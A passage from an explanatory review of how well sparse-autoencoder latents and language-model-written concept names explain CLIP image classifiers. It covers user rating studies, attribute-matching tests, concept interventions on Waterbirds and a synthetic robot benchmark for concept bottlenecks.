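Gong and colleagues also asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the concepts were visible features, whether they described the picture, and whether the explanation had a clear causal relationship to the prediction. On average, the volunteers rated discovered concepts higher than LaBo's phrases. LaBo's phrases did better on pictures of food, perhaps because they named ingredients and cooking methods.

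As in the SpLiCE ratings, the volunteers saw only correct predictions and none of the computation, so they could judge only whether the words seemed like good reasons.

The language model's filter gave the discovered concepts another advantage. The model was instructed to favour concepts that were visible and helped to distinguish the classes, and to avoid shortcuts such as unrelated backgrounds. The volunteers rated much the same qualities. Gong and colleagues included a version without the filter, and they credit the filter for the full version's win over both alternatives. It is therefore difficult to attribute the higher ratings to the use of an SAE.

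The filter could also hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose CLIP recognises strawberries mainly by the punnet. If the language model rejects "cardboard punnet" as a shortcut, the decomposition has to represent the punnet with other phrases, such as "small, red fruit" and "green leaves". The explanation becomes more plausible even though the classifier still uses the punnet.

Filtering for plausibility doesn't always produce plausible names either. The concepts that contributed most to a correct prediction of "Tibetan terrier" included "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". Those for a bassoon, which is a wooden instrument, included "a polished gold or silver musical instrument". Both phrases describe visible things, so the rule against invisible features would not exclude them.

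Rao and colleagues also ran a user study, but they compared SAE latents with neurons from CLIP's image vector rather than with phrases from a language model. They showed 22 participants the pictures that most strongly activated each of 15 latents and nine neurons. The participants rated whether the pictures shared a recognisable concept and whether the assigned name fitted it. The latents were rated higher on both questions.

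This supports the claim that latents are easier to recognise than neurons. The result for names is less clear because the two groups were named by different methods. Each latent got the word nearest to its direction, while CLIP-Dissect named the neurons. A better naming method could have helped either group. Participants also rated the latents with the weakest name matches as less consistent, so a few clear examples do not represent the whole SAE.

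A smaller test by Rao and colleagues is more relevant because it compares text directions with SAE latents on the same attributes. They used a dataset of scenes that people had labelled with 102 attributes. For each picture, they compared the set of attributes predicted by either method with the human labels:

Jaccard index = attributes in both sets / attributes in either set

If a method predicts "grass" and "water" for a scene labelled "grass" and "trees", one attribute is in both sets and three are in at least one, so the Jaccard index is 1/3. Multiplied by 100, the index was 18.3 for the latents and 22.0 for CLIP's own similarities to the attribute names, so the external phrases did better on this test. Both methods used the same vocabulary, with each attribute's threshold set on separate pictures.

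The test does not distinguish between two possible faults of the SAE: a latent may respond to the wrong thing, or the SAE may have no latent for an attribute. Rao and colleagues did not train the SAE for this dataset, and they dropped latents whose directions matched the attribute names poorly. Text directions agreed better with human labels, but this result does not show which scores affect a class prediction.

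### Tests that change the concepts

Rao and colleagues performed a concept intervention on the Waterbirds pictures, which Joseph and colleagues also used. Their classifier kept five named latents for each class, including "sparrow", "crow" and "forest" for landbirds and "gull", "ducks" and "beach" for waterbirds. The researchers used the names to sort the latents into bird concepts and other concepts, then removed one group or the other.

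| Concepts kept | Overall | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Bird concepts only | 89.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Other concepts only | 60.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% |

The two removals had opposite effects, so the improvement depended on which concepts were removed. Because the researchers chose the groups by the latents' names, the result also supports a broad distinction between bird and background latents, but it doesn't confirm each name. A latent called "gull" could respond to white birds in general and still help.

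However, Rao and colleagues ran this intervention only on their own bottleneck, not on LaBo, CDM or the label-free bottleneck, which they had included in the accuracy comparison. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-3's phrases would have responded better or worse to the same edits. A direct comparison would use five concepts per class from each bottleneck, have the same people sort the names without knowing their source, and include random removals of equally large contributions.

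Other intervention results are mixed. The deletion test in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* favoured activations tied to language, but it used an ordinary image classifier and did not check whether the activations were named correctly. On TAPAScore, which tests responses to edited pictures, linear probes trained on attribute labels outperformed SAE latents. This result supports directions learned from labels, but it does not extend to phrases that a language model wrote without seeing the pictures, and the test did not measure the effect on CLIP's class scores.

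A controlled benchmark could make a fuller test easier. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generate pictures of fictional robots whose class depends on known body parts, such as the shape of the head or feet. There are nine body parts and 7,680 possible robots. They can change the source of the concepts without changing the rule that assigns the robots to classes. They can also add errors to the concept labels or leave some labels out.

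Their intervention corrects a limited number of concept scores, starting with those most likely to change the prediction. They measure

gain = accuracy after correction − accuracy of an ordinary classifier

For example, if correction raises a bottleneck's accuracy from 78% to 88%, and an ordinary classifier reaches 85%, the gain over the classifier is 3 percentage points. Such a test can allow a person the same number of corrections for concepts discovered from a model as for concepts written by a language model. Unlike deletion, correction also depends on the concepts' names.

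Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks used the same bird dataset. Nobody knows the exact rule that connects its labelled attributes to the species, and many of its labels are noisy or missing. The robot benchmark supplies the rule, so a tester can tell whether a bottleneck failed because its concept list lacked an important part or because it scored a listed part incorrectly. But drawings with nine controlled parts are much simpler than photographs, and a bottleneck trained on them need not use CLIP. To compare explanations of CLIP, a tester would have to build both bottlenecks on its image encoder and still check their concept scores against CLIP's own predictions.
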